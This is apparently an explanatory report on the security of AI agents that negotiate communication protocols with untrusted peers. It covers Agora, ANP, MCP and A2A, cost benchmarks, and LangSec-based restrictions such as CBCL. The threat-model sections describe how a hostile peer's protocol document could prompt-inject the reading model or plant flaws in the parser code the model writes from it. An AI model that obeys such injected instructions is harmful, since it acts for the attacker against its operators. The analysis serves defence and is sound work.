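# Security risks when AI agents learn communication protocols from untrusted peers

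## How an AI agent learns a protocol from another agent

A communication protocol is a set of rules that define which messages the parties may send, what form the messages take, and what each one means. Web browsers, banks and mail servers depend on protocols that engineers agreed on in advance and then turned into software by hand. AI agents, programs in which a large language model decides what to do and calls other software to do it, can now do much of this work. Some can read another agent's description of an unfamiliar protocol, work out how to follow it, and write the code that handles all later messages.

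The other agent is often a peer, meaning an agent that someone else runs. It sends a protocol specification, a text that defines which messages the agents may send, their format, and their meaning. A careless or hostile peer can cause harm through this text, because a language model reads it and it may be turned into working software. Few studies have directly tested how agents handle a hostile specification, so most of the evidence on the risk comes from comparable systems. That evidence includes decades of records of bugs in message-handling code, and of attacks that made two computers use a weaker version of a protocol when both supported a stronger one. Researchers have also tested how today's agents react to hostile text in web pages and tool descriptions.

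Two public designs describe in detail how an agent can learn a protocol. One is Agora, from researchers at the University of Oxford and the company Eigent AI. The other is the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open design in which agents prove their identity, negotiate a protocol and generate code for it.

### Agora's weather example

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora through two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice manages bookings for a guided-tour service in London and warns users when heavy rain is likely on a booked date. Bob runs a weather service. Alice uses Meta's Llama 3 405B and Bob uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. At first, they communicate in plain English. Alice asks for the London forecast for 27 September 2024. Bob's model turns the question into a database query, then turns the result into a sentence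 forecasting rain, a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 mm of precipitation.

Exchanges like this cost money because both sides have to call a model, so after a while Alice looks for a suitable protocol that Bob already supports. It finds none and opens a negotiation. Alice proposes messages in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. The request would contain a date and a location, and the reply would contain a temperature, a precipitation figure and a weather condition. Alice also sets ground rules, including that the protocol should be simple and unambiguous, and that the code on each side will take in one string and return another. Bob replies with a fuller version that specifies the date format and the units, limits the weather condition to "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy", and includes a worked example. Alice accepts this version as their protocol.

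Each agent then writes a routine, which is code that handles its side of one protocol without calling the model again. From then on, Alice sends her question as a JSON object with two fields and Bob's code looks up the answer, with no human involved at any stage.

In the negotiation transcript, Alice chose the fields, but Bob wrote the detailed wording, which went into the final document unchanged. Alice's routine is therefore based on text that Bob's model wrote. The document also does not state how long a location may be or what Bob should send back for a city missing from the database, so the code on each side has to handle such cases on its own. None of this did any harm in the demonstration, where the same researchers ran both agents and both agents cooperated.

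### The steps of an Agora exchange

Agora is a meta-protocol, a protocol for agreeing on which protocol to use. It requires only that messages travel over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that ordinary websites use, inside a small JSON wrapper. Plain-text specifications called protocol documents define everything else. Existing internet standards can also serve as protocol documents, since most already describe a protocol in full.

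Each of these documents is identified by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so no central body has to assign names. Changing even one character in the file gives a different hash, so a receiver can use the hash to check that it has the right file. Agora uses a hash function called SHA-1.

An exchange then runs as follows:

1. The sender transmits three things: the hash of the protocol document, a list of addresses where the receiver can download the document, and the message itself. For a message in plain language, the hash is null and the list is empty.
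2. The receiver looks for the document among those it already has. If it has no copy, it downloads one, either from an address on the sender's list or from some other repository.
3. The receiver computes the hash of the download and compares it with the hash in the message. If the two match, it stores the document for future use.
4. If the receiver cannot use the protocol, or chooses not to, it replies with the status "rejected".
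5. Otherwise it works out an answer with a language model, a routine, or some combination of the two, and sends it back with a status of "success" or "failure".

The third step, comparing hashes, comes from the paper's description of its working demonstrations. The more formal specification in the appendix omits this step, so the agent uses the document as soon as it has fetched it. A developer who worked only from the appendix could easily leave the check out.

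The receiver may handle the fifth step differently over time. Marro and colleagues expect an agent to use its model to answer the first requests under a new protocol, then have the model write a routine once the repeated calls become expensive. The model may therefore follow a protocol document for a few days before turning it into code. If a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents can go back to plain language.

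In Agora, an agent can publish a list of the protocols it supports at a standard web address, so that other agents can look for one they also support. Routines can call other routines, and a protocol document can refer to others by their hashes, so an agent that accepts one document may have to fetch and read several.

In June 2026, the page for Agora's Python library, *agora protocol*, still listed version 0.2.0 and had a notice that the library was in open beta and that users should expect breaking changes. In the library's sample program, which is also about the weather, a developer writes an empty function with a name, an input and a comment describing the result, and the library converts it into a task for another agent.

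### ANP's six steps

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, describe a more elaborate system, and cite the Agora paper for the idea of combining a meta-protocol with code generation. ANP has three layers. The lowest handles identity and encryption, the middle one handles negotiation, and the top one lets agents describe themselves and find one another. Negotiation has six steps:

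1. Request. Agent A describes in natural language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back. It also proposes candidate protocols, including data formats and ways to process the data.
2. Negotiation. Agent B uses a model to read the request and compares it with its own abilities. It can refuse, accept, or make a counter-proposal, and the rounds continue until the two agree or give up.
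3. Code generation and deployment. Each side generates code for the agreed protocol and puts it into service.
4. Joint testing. The two agents negotiate a set of test data and use it to debug the protocol and the code together.
5. Live use. The agents exchange real messages, and the generated code processes them.
6. Renegotiation. If requirements change, the agents go through the process again.

ANP agents write code right after they agree on a protocol, whereas an Agora agent may never write any. ANP also includes a testing step, which Agora's specification lacks. Testing should catch honest mistakes, such as two programs that use different date formats. It offers less protection against a hostile peer, which can influence the test data, so a successful test is weak evidence about how the code handles messages the peer left out.

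Because negotiation takes time, Chang and colleagues suggest that agents save the results, reuse them when a similar need comes up, and share them so other agents can look them up. They leave open how to reward agents for uploading results and how agents should settle on a common protocol when several exist.

ANP has since stopped using this process by default. By autumn 2026 *AgentConnect*, the project's software kit and reference implementation, listed meta-protocol negotiation under "Legacy / specialized modules", available for compatibility or advanced experiments. In its quick-start guide, a developer writes ordinary Python functions, and the kit generates a description of the agent, a machine-readable list of the functions that other agents can call, and an address that accepts the calls. The calls use JSON-RPC, an existing standard for running a function on another machine. An agent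 that follows this guide doesn't negotiate a protocol or write new message-handling code. So probably few agents in everyday use write software from a peer's specification, though both projects still make this possible.

### How MCP and A2A differ

Two other standards avoid most of this machinery. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents find and call tools on outside servers. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents advertise their abilities and delegate tasks to one another. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) similarly describes MCP as connecting an agent to resources, and A2A and ANP as connecting agents from different providers. The newsletter Turing Post reported in September 2026 that Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 and that the project had released a stable version 1.0 in March 2026.

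The maintainers of MCP and A2A decide the message format in advance. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that the two standards standardise the syntax of agent messages. They leave it to each MCP server to describe what its tools do, and to each A2A agent to describe its skills. The receiving model reads these descriptions to decide what to call and what to send. An MCP or A2A agent therefore acts on text written by strangers, even though it does not need to learn a message format from them.

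| System | Who decides the message format | What text the other side supplies | Whether an agent writes code from that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | The agents, or the author of an existing protocol document | Negotiation messages and protocol documents | Yes, once traffic makes it worthwhile |
| ANP, 2025 white paper | The agents, by negotiation | Requests, counter-proposals and agent descriptions | Yes, after agreement |
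| ANP, 2026 quick start | JSON-RPC, plus the other agent's list of functions | Agent descriptions and lists of functions | Not required |
| MCP | The standard | Tool descriptions | Not required |
| A2A | The standard | Descriptions of skills, and task messages | Not required |

Results on hostile tool descriptions in MCP are directly relevant to what happens when a model reads a peer's protocol document, but much less relevant to what happens after the model has turned the document into a program.

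### Where a peer's text takes effect

A peer's text can influence an agent at four points, and the first is when a model reads it. The danger is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. An agent summarising a web page can, at least in principle, ignore every instruction on the page, but an agent learning a protocol has to follow the document's instructions about message formats. It must also disregard any instructions that go beyond those, and no sharp line in the text separates the two kinds.

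Besides the final document, the model reads every message the peer sends during negotiation and the description the peer uses to introduce itself. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) allows an agent to write that description entirely in natural language, although it recommends a structured format so that different models interpret it consistently. The framework is an ANP-based proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard.

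Next, the agent writes a code routine from the text. The routine repeats the model's interpretation of the document every time it runs, until someone replaces it, whereas a model that only reads a bad specification may give one bad answer and a better one later. The routine also runs with whatever access the agent gives it. Even a document with no obvious trick can cause an error, because if it leaves out a limit or a check, the code may leave it out too.

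The third point comes later, when the finished code handles messages. A routine has to contain a parser, which is code that turns incoming bytes into structures a program can work on. In the weather example, the parser in Bob's routine takes a string from Alice and extracts a date and a location. In another use case in the Agora paper, Bob turns the JSON it receives directly into a database query. The paper presents this as an advantage, since Bob saves a model call and Alice learns nothing about how the database works inside. But a peer's input then passes through only freshly generated code before it reaches the database. A hostile peer can exploit this even with a reasonable protocol document if the parser that a model wrote from it has a bug.

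Finally, shared stores can pass a document on to agents that have never dealt with its author. The largest test in the Agora paper used 85 assistant agents, 15 agents that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery, and three databases of protocol documents. After an assistant had contacted a service three times about one kind of task, its model checked whether the service or the assistant's assigned database already had a suitable protocol. After five contacts without one, the assistant negotiated a new protocol and submitted it to the database. After every ten queries in the network, one of the databases shared its documents with its neighbours. Documents could carry a name or a short description to help agents choose one quickly.

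Over 1,000 queries, the agents increasingly settled on common protocols, as the researchers had hoped. The same mechanism would spread a bad document just as well as a good one. The published account describes no review before a document enters a database. The test included no hostile agents, so it did not measure how far a bad document would spread.

### Three kinds of attacker

The peer has the most direct access because it takes part in the negotiation, writes some or all of the specification, and sends the messages that the resulting code will parse. In Agora it also supplies both the hash and the list of download addresses, so a matching hash shows only that the receiver got the file the peer intended. Encryption does not help either, because the peer sends the harmful text deliberately. ANP's white paper recommends trusting no participant by default, authenticating every interaction,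 and granting only the permissions a task needs. However, its account of negotiation has no step in which an agent checks a proposal for hostile content. Agent B checks only whether it can do what agent A requests and whether the candidate protocols suit it.

The attacker could also be whoever stores the document, such as the company that hosts a download address, the operator of a protocol database, or someone who has broken into either. This attacker can replace the document, which Agora's hash check is meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues include a cryptographic proof in agent descriptions for a similar reason. Neither measure prevents the attacker from withholding a document or choosing which documents to offer. That choice matters in a system like the one Zhou and colleagues propose, where a central registration server keeps the descriptions of all agents and answers each search with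 a list of matches.

The last attacker sits on the network path between the two agents. HTTPS should keep an outsider from reading or changing messages, but this protection is less certain if the path includes a relay that can decrypt them. The proposal by Zhou and colleagues includes an optional communication server that forwards messages between agents and can also block them or act as a proxy for monitoring. ANP's white paper addresses this problem with end-to-end encryption, which lets a third party forward messages but not decrypt them. Someone on the path can still delay or drop messages, and the outcome then depends on how the agents handle a failed exchange.

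## The case for letting agents negotiate their own protocols

### The communication trilemma

Supporters of negotiated protocols start from three properties that a network of agents should ideally have, which Marro and colleagues call versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile network can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one costs little to run, and a portable one takes little programming effort to join. Marro and colleagues argue that no single message format does well on all three, and call this the Agent Communication Trilemma.

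The evidence for this claim consists of examples, not a proof. Open Banking, a standard for exchanging bank data, is cheap to run and fairly easy to implement because it uses a fixed set of familiar concepts, but it can carry only banking data. The formats of the Semantic Web, which express facts as linked statements, can describe almost anything, but a programmer has to build the vocabulary into each agent. A program that receives a temperature in Celsius, for example, must already have some representation of both "temperature" and "Celsius". Plain language covers any subject and needs almost no programming, but every message requires a call to a model, which costs far more than running ordinary software, and the model may misread an ambiguous sentence.

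Agora uses different formats for different traffic. Agents handle their most frequent exchanges with existing standards and human-written code. For less frequent exchanges, or those with no standard, they agree on structured messages and have a model write the routines to handle them. They use plain language for rare requests. If an exchange is frequent for only one side, that side can use a routine while the other uses a model. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols, describes this as a gradual move from free conversation to fully specified exchanges.

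Chang and colleagues make a similar case for ANP. They say that protocols designed by engineers are expensive to develop, slow to update and hard to adapt to new situations, while natural language takes a lot of computation to process and is less accurate.

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) adds an economic argument. Connecting two services normally takes weeks of engineering, and dominant companies have little reason to make it easier, since customers who can move their data can leave. An agent that reads a service's documentation and writes the connecting code removes much of that work. Marro and Torr accept that this brings new security risks, but they consider the risks solvable and the benefits large enough to justify going ahead.

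### What the Agora tests measured

The cost evidence comes from the two demonstrations in the October 2024 paper. In the weather example, which used Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o, negotiating the protocol and writing both routines cost $0.043 in model calls. One exchange in plain language cost $0.020 on average. If running a finished routine costs practically nothing, the agents save money from the third exchange onwards (0.043 ÷ 0.020 = 2.15). Ten exchanges would cost $0.043 instead of $0.20.

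The models and prices are now out of date, but the break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so it would stay the same if all model prices fell by the same proportion. It would come later if agents did more work before accepting a protocol. For example, if a security review of the document cost as much as one plain-language exchange, the agents would start saving at the fourth exchange instead of the third.

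The larger demonstration had 100 agents, of which 38 used GPT-4o, 32 used Llama 3 405B and 30 used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Handling 1,000 queries cost $36.23 when the agents used only plain language and $7.67, or 79% less, when they used Agora. The gap was small at first and grew as more agents switched to routines.

Even with Agora, plain-language messages accounted for 54% of the cost. Checking whether an existing protocol suited a task accounted for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for only 6%. A single negotiation cost more than any other single activity, but agents could reuse protocols that others had negotiated. Much of the saving therefore depended on agents accepting documents from a shared database, through which a harmful document could also spread.

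The set-up suited Agora in other ways. The researchers gave a few assistants far more queries than the rest, so the same exchanges came up often. Every task needed only one request and one reply, and some tools were stand-ins, such as one that went through the steps of assigning a taxi without sending one. A network with more varied or longer conversations could save much less.

### Later tests and use

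The closest later test is *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026). Pairs of agents acting for different organisations bargained over a purchase with five terms, including the unit price and the number of seats. In one condition they used English throughout, and in another they first negotiated a shorter notation and then bargained in it. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano paired with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

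The agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 dialogues, but agreed on the purchase in only 9. They did worse in English, reaching a deal in under 1% of 118 dialogues, so the notation probably did not cause the low success rate. The sessions with a negotiated notation cost 52% as much as the English ones, but mainly because they ended sooner, usually in deadlock. Lee calculated that the agents would need between 20 and 70 turns to recover the cost of negotiating, while the English sessions averaged 17.6 turns.

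This is far worse than Agora's three exchanges, mainly because Lee's agents never wrote routines. A model still read and wrote every message, and the shorter notation reduced the cost per turn by only 5 to 6%. The test covers channels such as email between companies, where neither side can install code on the other's system or control how the other reads a message. So Agora's result still holds for agents that replace the model with code, but agreeing on a compact format saves little by itself.

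Lee also recorded each side's costs separately, while the Agora figures combine them. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku bargained with Alibaba's Qwen Flash, one party paid about 20% less than in English and the other saved nothing. If the model providers could reuse 90% of earlier text at a discount, the second party would have paid 7% more than in English. An agent therefore can't rely on a peer's claim that a new protocol will save them both money.

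*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared Agora and ANP with A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), an IBM design that has since merged into A2A. It kept the model, prompts and tasks the same and changed only the protocol.

| Protocol | Mean time per request in a busy queue | Success score on document questions | Share of earlier answer rate kept after agents crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
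| ACP | 9.66 s | 5.25 | 92% |
| A2A | 9.70 s | 9.29 | 99% |
| ANP | 11.36 s | 7.28 | 87% |
| Agora | 13.14 s | 6.27 | 81% |

Agora was the slowest and lost the most when agents failed. But the benchmark did not measure spending on model calls, which Agora is meant to reduce, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 cost results. It does show that a flexible protocol can be slower and less reliable than a simpler fixed one.

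There is little public evidence that agents negotiate their own protocols outside research. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) judged that proposals like Agora were at a very early stage and might not be widely accepted. Agora's library was still in beta in mid-2026, and ANP had moved negotiation out of its main path by that autumn. MCP and A2A, which have fixed message formats, had become the de facto standards for connecting agents, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026).

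### Security arguments for negotiation

Negotiation could also make agents safer in some respects. When two agents communicate in plain language, a model reads every message, and any message could contain a prompt injection. Once a routine handles the messages, the model no longer reads them. If a date field contains an instruction, a routine that checks the field will reject it as an invalid date. The routine is also easier to test than a model because it gives the same answer to the same input.

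This protection is limited because a model still has to read the specification and write the routine. Agora's agents also fall back on plain language when a routine fails, so the model may return to the conversation just when something has gone wrong.

A narrow format can also protect private data. In the database example from Marro and colleagues, Alice can ask only what the agreed fields allow, whereas a model that answers free-form questions might reveal more than its owner intended. The paper describes this as an illustration and reports no test in which Alice tries to get more than the fields allow.

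Both benefits come from fixed fields and ordinary code, so a human-written standard would provide them too. Negotiation extends them to tasks that have no standard, where agents would otherwise use plain language. For those tasks, the security comparison is between a model that reads every message from a peer and one that reads a single document and turns it into code.

### ANP's safeguards

ANP adds its own identity check. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a type of digital identity standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A public document linked to the identifier lists the agent's public keys. When an agent first contacts another, it signs the request with its private key, and the receiver checks the signature against the published key, so no central authority has to vouch for either agent.

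A receiver can therefore tell which identity sent a specification and block that identity if the specification turns out to be harmful. But a valid signature does not show that the sender is honest. Chang and colleagues also advise users to keep separate identities for different activities, such as shopping and food delivery. This protects privacy but makes it harder to connect one identity's bad record to the same user's other identities.

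ANP also divides actions by risk. An agent may approve low-risk actions, such as looking up public information, with its own key. High-risk actions, such as transferring money or disclosing private information, require a signature from a separate key that only the user can unlock, for example with a fingerprint or password. Chang and colleagues recommend storing the two kinds of key separately and logging every sensitive signature. Agents should also send only the fields required for each request.

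Human approval could stop a deceived agent from making a payment, if the user notices that something is wrong. The white paper's examples of high-risk actions do not include accepting a protocol or deploying code written for it, so an agent could do both without asking anyone. Human approval and least trust, which ANP also recommends, limit what an agent can do after accepting a bad specification. They would work equally well for agents that use a fixed standard.

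### The case for fixed standards

The rival view is that agents should use only protocols that people have written and reviewed. Several groups make a broader case for standards. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, by Vos, Chari and colleagues, argues that agents need a minimal set of shared standards for their networks to be open and secure. *Standardizing AI Agent Protocols* (Atri, 2026) draws on discussions in a W3C group and argues that ad hoc interfaces fail to provide security and predictable behaviour at scale. A W3C Community Group white paper also calls for standard agent protocols, but it includes ANP among the candidates, so supporting standards does not always mean opposing negotiation.

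The main security advantage of a standard is that people can examine it before anyone relies on it. Many organisations then use the same text and often the same code, so a flaw that one of them finds can be fixed for all. Version 1.0 of A2A, for example, introduced signed descriptions of agents to make impersonation harder. Two agents that negotiate a private protocol have no outside reviewers, and perhaps nobody else will ever look at their code.

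In Lee's experiment, the fixed notation had another advantage, because he had a program that could check whether messages followed it. Across all the pairs of models, agents negotiated a notation in 285 dialogues, and none matched his. He would have needed a new program to check each of those dialogues, so he could not measure how well the agents followed the rules they had agreed on. An organisation that wants to monitor its agents' traffic would face the same problem.

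The drawback of a strict rule is that most tasks have no standard, and standards take a long time to write. Marro and Torr argue that limiting agents to narrow, human-approved tasks would lose much of the benefit of connecting them automatically. They would instead give each agent a signed document listing what it may access, run it in an isolated environment and monitor it continuously. But they concede that unreviewed generated code can hide bugs and dependencies, and they want the community to maintain public reference code for common needs such as authentication and error handling.

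The two sides disagree mostly about tasks that are too frequent to handle in plain language and have no suitable standard. The Agora paper encourages programmers to supply existing, standardised implementations so that the model does not have to rewrite them. A developer who follows this advice would use negotiated protocols only for those tasks.

*AGTP* (2026), a draft proposal for an agent protocol, takes a position in between. It fixes eighteen basic methods (types of request) and lets an agent and a server negotiate any others in a single round trip. A companion specification provides a curated catalogue of methods. Agents would keep some flexibility, but people would have reviewed many of the methods that agents could agree on.

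### Tests without hostile participants

In the Agora demonstrations, the researchers wrote every agent's prompts, gave the agents each other's addresses and set up the connections by hand, and no agent was hostile. In the large test, they report only 8 failures in 1,000 queries, all because Google's service did not respond. The paper has no threat model, which would describe who might attack the system and what they could do. Its cost figures therefore apply to a network in which agents can safely accept any document they find.

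The later tests only partly fill this gap. Lee's agents competed for a better deal, but neither tried to harm the other through the notation. Du and colleagues did test some attacks, including weakening encryption, replaying old messages and taking over sessions. ANP and a specially hardened version of Agora had all five security properties they examined, while A2A and ACP lacked two. However, these attacks targeted the connection between agents, and Agora's result partly reflects the researchers' own security settings. Their reliability test simulated crashes, not sabotage, and they do not claim to cover hostile workloads. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) has since analysed possible threats to Agora, ANP, MCP and A2A, but none of the cost or performance tests includes a peer that writes a harmful specification.

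## The case for restricting the language a peer may teach

Some researchers would let agents teach each other new kinds of message, but only kinds that a program can check completely before anything acts on them. The idea comes from language-theoretic security (LangSec), an approach to computer security that Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to develop in 2009. Its supporters trace many security failures to message formats too complicated to check reliably. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono argue that LangSec applies whenever a model produces output in a fixed format or calls a tool. In April 2026 Hugo O'Connor of Anuna Research published CBCL, an agent language designed around LangSec's rules.

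### Valid messages as a language

An attacker who has no account on a computer can often still send it messages. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe a successful attack of this kind as a program, written as input, that runs on the bugs and leftover features of the software that reads it. They call the accidental computer formed by these bugs and features a "weird machine".

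One way to prevent such attacks is to treat the valid messages of a protocol as a formal language, which is a set of strings. For the weather protocol in the Agora demonstration, the set of valid requests contains every JSON object with a location and a date in the agreed format, and nothing else. The part of a program that decides whether an input belongs to the set is called a recognizer.

Every program that takes input has a recognizer, even if nobody designed one. Programmers often write it by hand and scatter its checks among code that already acts on the data, with a length check in one function and a date check in another. The movement's website, LANGSEC, calls this a "shotgun parser". One function may then rely on a check that no other function makes. A routine that a model writes from a peer's document can have the same flaw, especially if the document, like Alice and Bob's, leaves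 out limits.

### Classes of language

Some languages are harder to recognise than others. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts them into classes by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them.

A **regular** language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. Dates in the form 2024-09-27 are an example, since a program reading one character at a time only has to track its position in the pattern.

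A **deterministic context-free** language can contain structures nested to any depth, such as the balanced brackets in (()()). The machine must keep track of any number of open brackets, so it needs a stack, a memory that can grow without limit but gives access only to the item added last. The next character and the top of the stack always determine what the machine does, so it never has to guess. The syntax of JSON belongs to this class.

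The wider class of **context-free** languages includes some for which the machine has to guess. One is the set of even-length strings that read the same backwards, such as abba. A machine could store the first half on its stack and compare it with the second half, but nothing marks the middle. A context-free language's grammar, the set of rules that defines it, can also be ambiguous, giving one string two structures. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) cite the example of nested "if" statements in programming languages, where an "else" could belong to either "if", in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*.

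**Context-sensitive** languages include formats in which the value of one part determines the structure of another. In 5:hello, the number gives the length of the text after it. If lengths have no upper limit, a single stack is not enough to check them. Many network protocols, including HTTP, have length fields.

An unrestricted language may be impossible to check. One example is the set of all computer programs that eventually stop. Running a program that stops will confirm that it does, but if a program is still running after a year, there may be no way to tell whether it will ever stop.

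| Class | Example | Can a program always tell whether a string is valid? | Can a program always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 2024-09-27 | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | (()()) | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free in general | abba | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | 5:hello | Yes, but sometimes very slowly | No |
| Unrestricted | Programs that eventually stop | No | No |

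### What no program can always check

Checking whether an input is valid is undecidable for unrestricted languages, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a program's checks are then unlikely to match what its programmers assume about the data, and that no amount of testing will find all the mismatches.

Sassaman and colleagues give the example of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. SQL could once express only limited computations, but the addition of recursive queries allowed it to express any computation. Software can still check whether a query is grammatical, but it cannot always predict what the query will do. Most applications need only a few kinds of query, so they recommend defining a small, safe part of SQL for each application and rejecting everything else. The same restriction could apply to Bob's routine,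 which turns Alice's messages into database queries.

Checking whether two parsers are equivalent becomes undecidable much sooner, once a language needs a nondeterministic machine to parse it. This matters when two agents write separate routines from the same document, because each relies on the other to read every message the same way. For instance, web browsers and certificate authorities have disagreed about which website a security certificate names. A traffic monitor can also miss an attack if it reads a message differently from the agent it protects.

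Two parsers must also agree on a string's structure, because they can accept the same nested "if" statement but attach its "else" to different places. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, so two parsers that follow this grammar correctly will find the same structure. The 2011 technical report wrongly states that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. Even-length palindromes such as abba have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine with one stack cannot recognise them without guessing.

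These theorems limit what a single method can do for every possible language. A programmer may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, even for a complicated format. Sassaman and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a system whose valid inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure", but this is a judgement based on experience with bugs rather than a mathematical result.

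Such a restriction would also rule out much of the software now in use. Wallach (2025) said in *Parsers*, a talk at the LangSec workshop, that context-free grammars are well understood but "can't describe actual formats". Wallach works at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which has funded work on safer parsers for complex documents. LangSec is therefore much easier to apply to a new format, such as one that two agents are about to negotiate, than to an old one that millions of programs already use.

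### LangSec's working rules

The most basic rule is to recognise the whole input before acting on any of it. Under this rule, Bob's routine would confirm that a message has exactly the two agreed fields, with a real date and a permitted location, before sending anything to the database. If any part failed, it would reject the entire message.

Another rule is that a parser should have no more computational power than the format needs. Sassaman and colleagues regard this power as a privilege, like access to a file, because an attacker who finds a bug can use whatever power the parser has. If messages never need nested lists, the format should not allow them. Most agents could follow this rule for simple tasks. The weather request format, for example, could be a regular language if it limited the length of fields and fixed their order.

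The remaining rule is that an agent should not guess what malformed input means. Sassaman and colleagues advise programmers to generate the recognizer from a written grammar instead of coding it by hand, and some tools can also prove that the generated parser is correct. An agent following this advice would need a grammar from its peer as well as a prose description, but the Agora specification does not require a grammar.

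These rules apply regardless of who sent the message. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) warns that authenticating a sender is no substitute for checking the data. The contents of ANP's signed requests therefore still need to be checked.

### The dispute over Postel's advice

The rule against guessing conflicts with one of the best-known principles of internet engineering. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited the specification of the basic internet protocol TCP, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. He expected people to interpret the specification differently and wanted their programs to work together anyway.

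Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, gives a qualified defence of the principle. Suppose version 1 of a protocol has an unused field that senders should set to zero. If receivers ignore the field, a later version can use it and old programs will continue to work. If receivers rejected any other value, introducing the later version would break the old programs.

Allman, who developed the mail program Sendmail, also describes where tolerance has done harm. Web browsers accept pages with missing closing tags, and such pages became so common that every browser now must handle them. He recommends strict checks for digital certificates, where an unexpected character could indicate an attack, and moderate tolerance elsewhere.

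Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus think many programmers have misread Postel. He wrote in 1980 that a program should overlook technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". A 1989 internet standard repeats his advice and adds that programmers should assume the network is full of malevolent senders. Sassaman and his coauthors argue that meaning can stay clear despite an error only if the format is simple and unambiguous. They propose rewording Postel's advice to "Be definite about what you accept."

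They still let a program accept some unknown input, for example an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, because the code cannot change how the program reads the rest of the message. The same reasoning would permit Allman's unused field, so the two positions are closer than their slogans make them seem.

The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical direction of internet standards, set out its view in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). The board accepts that software must survive other programs' bugs and deliberate attacks, but it no longer treats tolerating unexpected input as best practice in every situation.

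Thomson and Schinazi describe how such tolerance makes a protocol decay. One program makes a mistake, developers change other programs to accept it, and eventually every new program has to accept it too. For example, some servers used to drop an encrypted connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were widely used, so client developers had to work around the bug. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programs stop with a clear error when they receive input the specification does not cover, and that the protocol's maintainers then improve the specification.

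The advice has some exceptions. In BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, a network can pass on an invalid value that it copied from another network. The original standard required the receiver to reset the connection, but many networks handled the error more gently, and a later standard set precise rules for doing so. The advice also applies only where people can update their software. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere. *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2017), an earlier draft, made the case more bluntly.

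Language models revive this dispute in a stronger form. A model can often work out what the sender of a garbled message probably meant, which makes it about as liberal a receiver as one could build. Agora relies on this ability when a routine fails and the agents return to plain language. An Agora document also cannot change without getting a new hash. Thomson and Schinazi observe that when a specification never changes, programs that interpret it differently can work together only by tolerating the differences.

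But agents need tolerance less than the engineers of the 1980s did. Negotiating a protocol takes Alice and Bob so little effort that they could stop at an error and agree on a better document. However, a peer that causes errors on purpose would then get another chance to supply text for a model to read.

### CBCL's shipment-tracking dialect

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies LangSec to agents that teach each other. CBCL stands for Common Business Communication Language, which the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in 1982 as a language that businesses' computers could extend over time. In the 1990s, researchers created agent languages such as KQML, which had standard message types and let communities agree on new ones. Nobody checked the additions, and O'Connor cites surveys that found that incompatible dialects had spread.

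CBCL has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask" and "reply", and every message is a nested list in brackets. An agent can add a dialect, a named set of new message types. The definition is itself an ordinary CBCL message, so a receiver needs only one parser, and an attacker has only one to search for bugs.

O'Connor's main example is a dialect called "logistics", which adds one message type, "track-shipment". Its definition contains:

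- limits on how deeply messages may nest (16 levels), how long they may become after expansion (4,096 characters) and how long checking may take (one second)
- the information a sender supplies, which is a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority
- a template for the core message that "track-shipment" stands for, a "tell" message that passes a shipment request to a tracking service
- a worked example, with an input and the output it should produce

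An agent learns the dialect and uses it as follows:

1. A peer sends the definition. Agents can also ask each other which dialects they support, and pass on definitions they have already learned.
2. The receiver parses the definition with its normal parser and rejects it if it is not a valid CBCL message.
3. The receiver checks the definition against three safety rules. It can also verify a signature and a hash.
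4. If the definition passes, the receiver installs it. Before claiming to support the dialect, it should run the worked example through its own software and compare the result.
5. From then on, it accepts short messages such as `(lang logistics (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))`.

The software expands this short message into the full one, which tells the tracking service about package PKG-123 and its route. The sender gave no priority, so the template fills in "normal".

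A template can contain fixed text, insert the sender's values, choose between a limited number of alternatives, and put several expressions in a row, but it cannot repeat a step. The software expands each message once and never expands the result.

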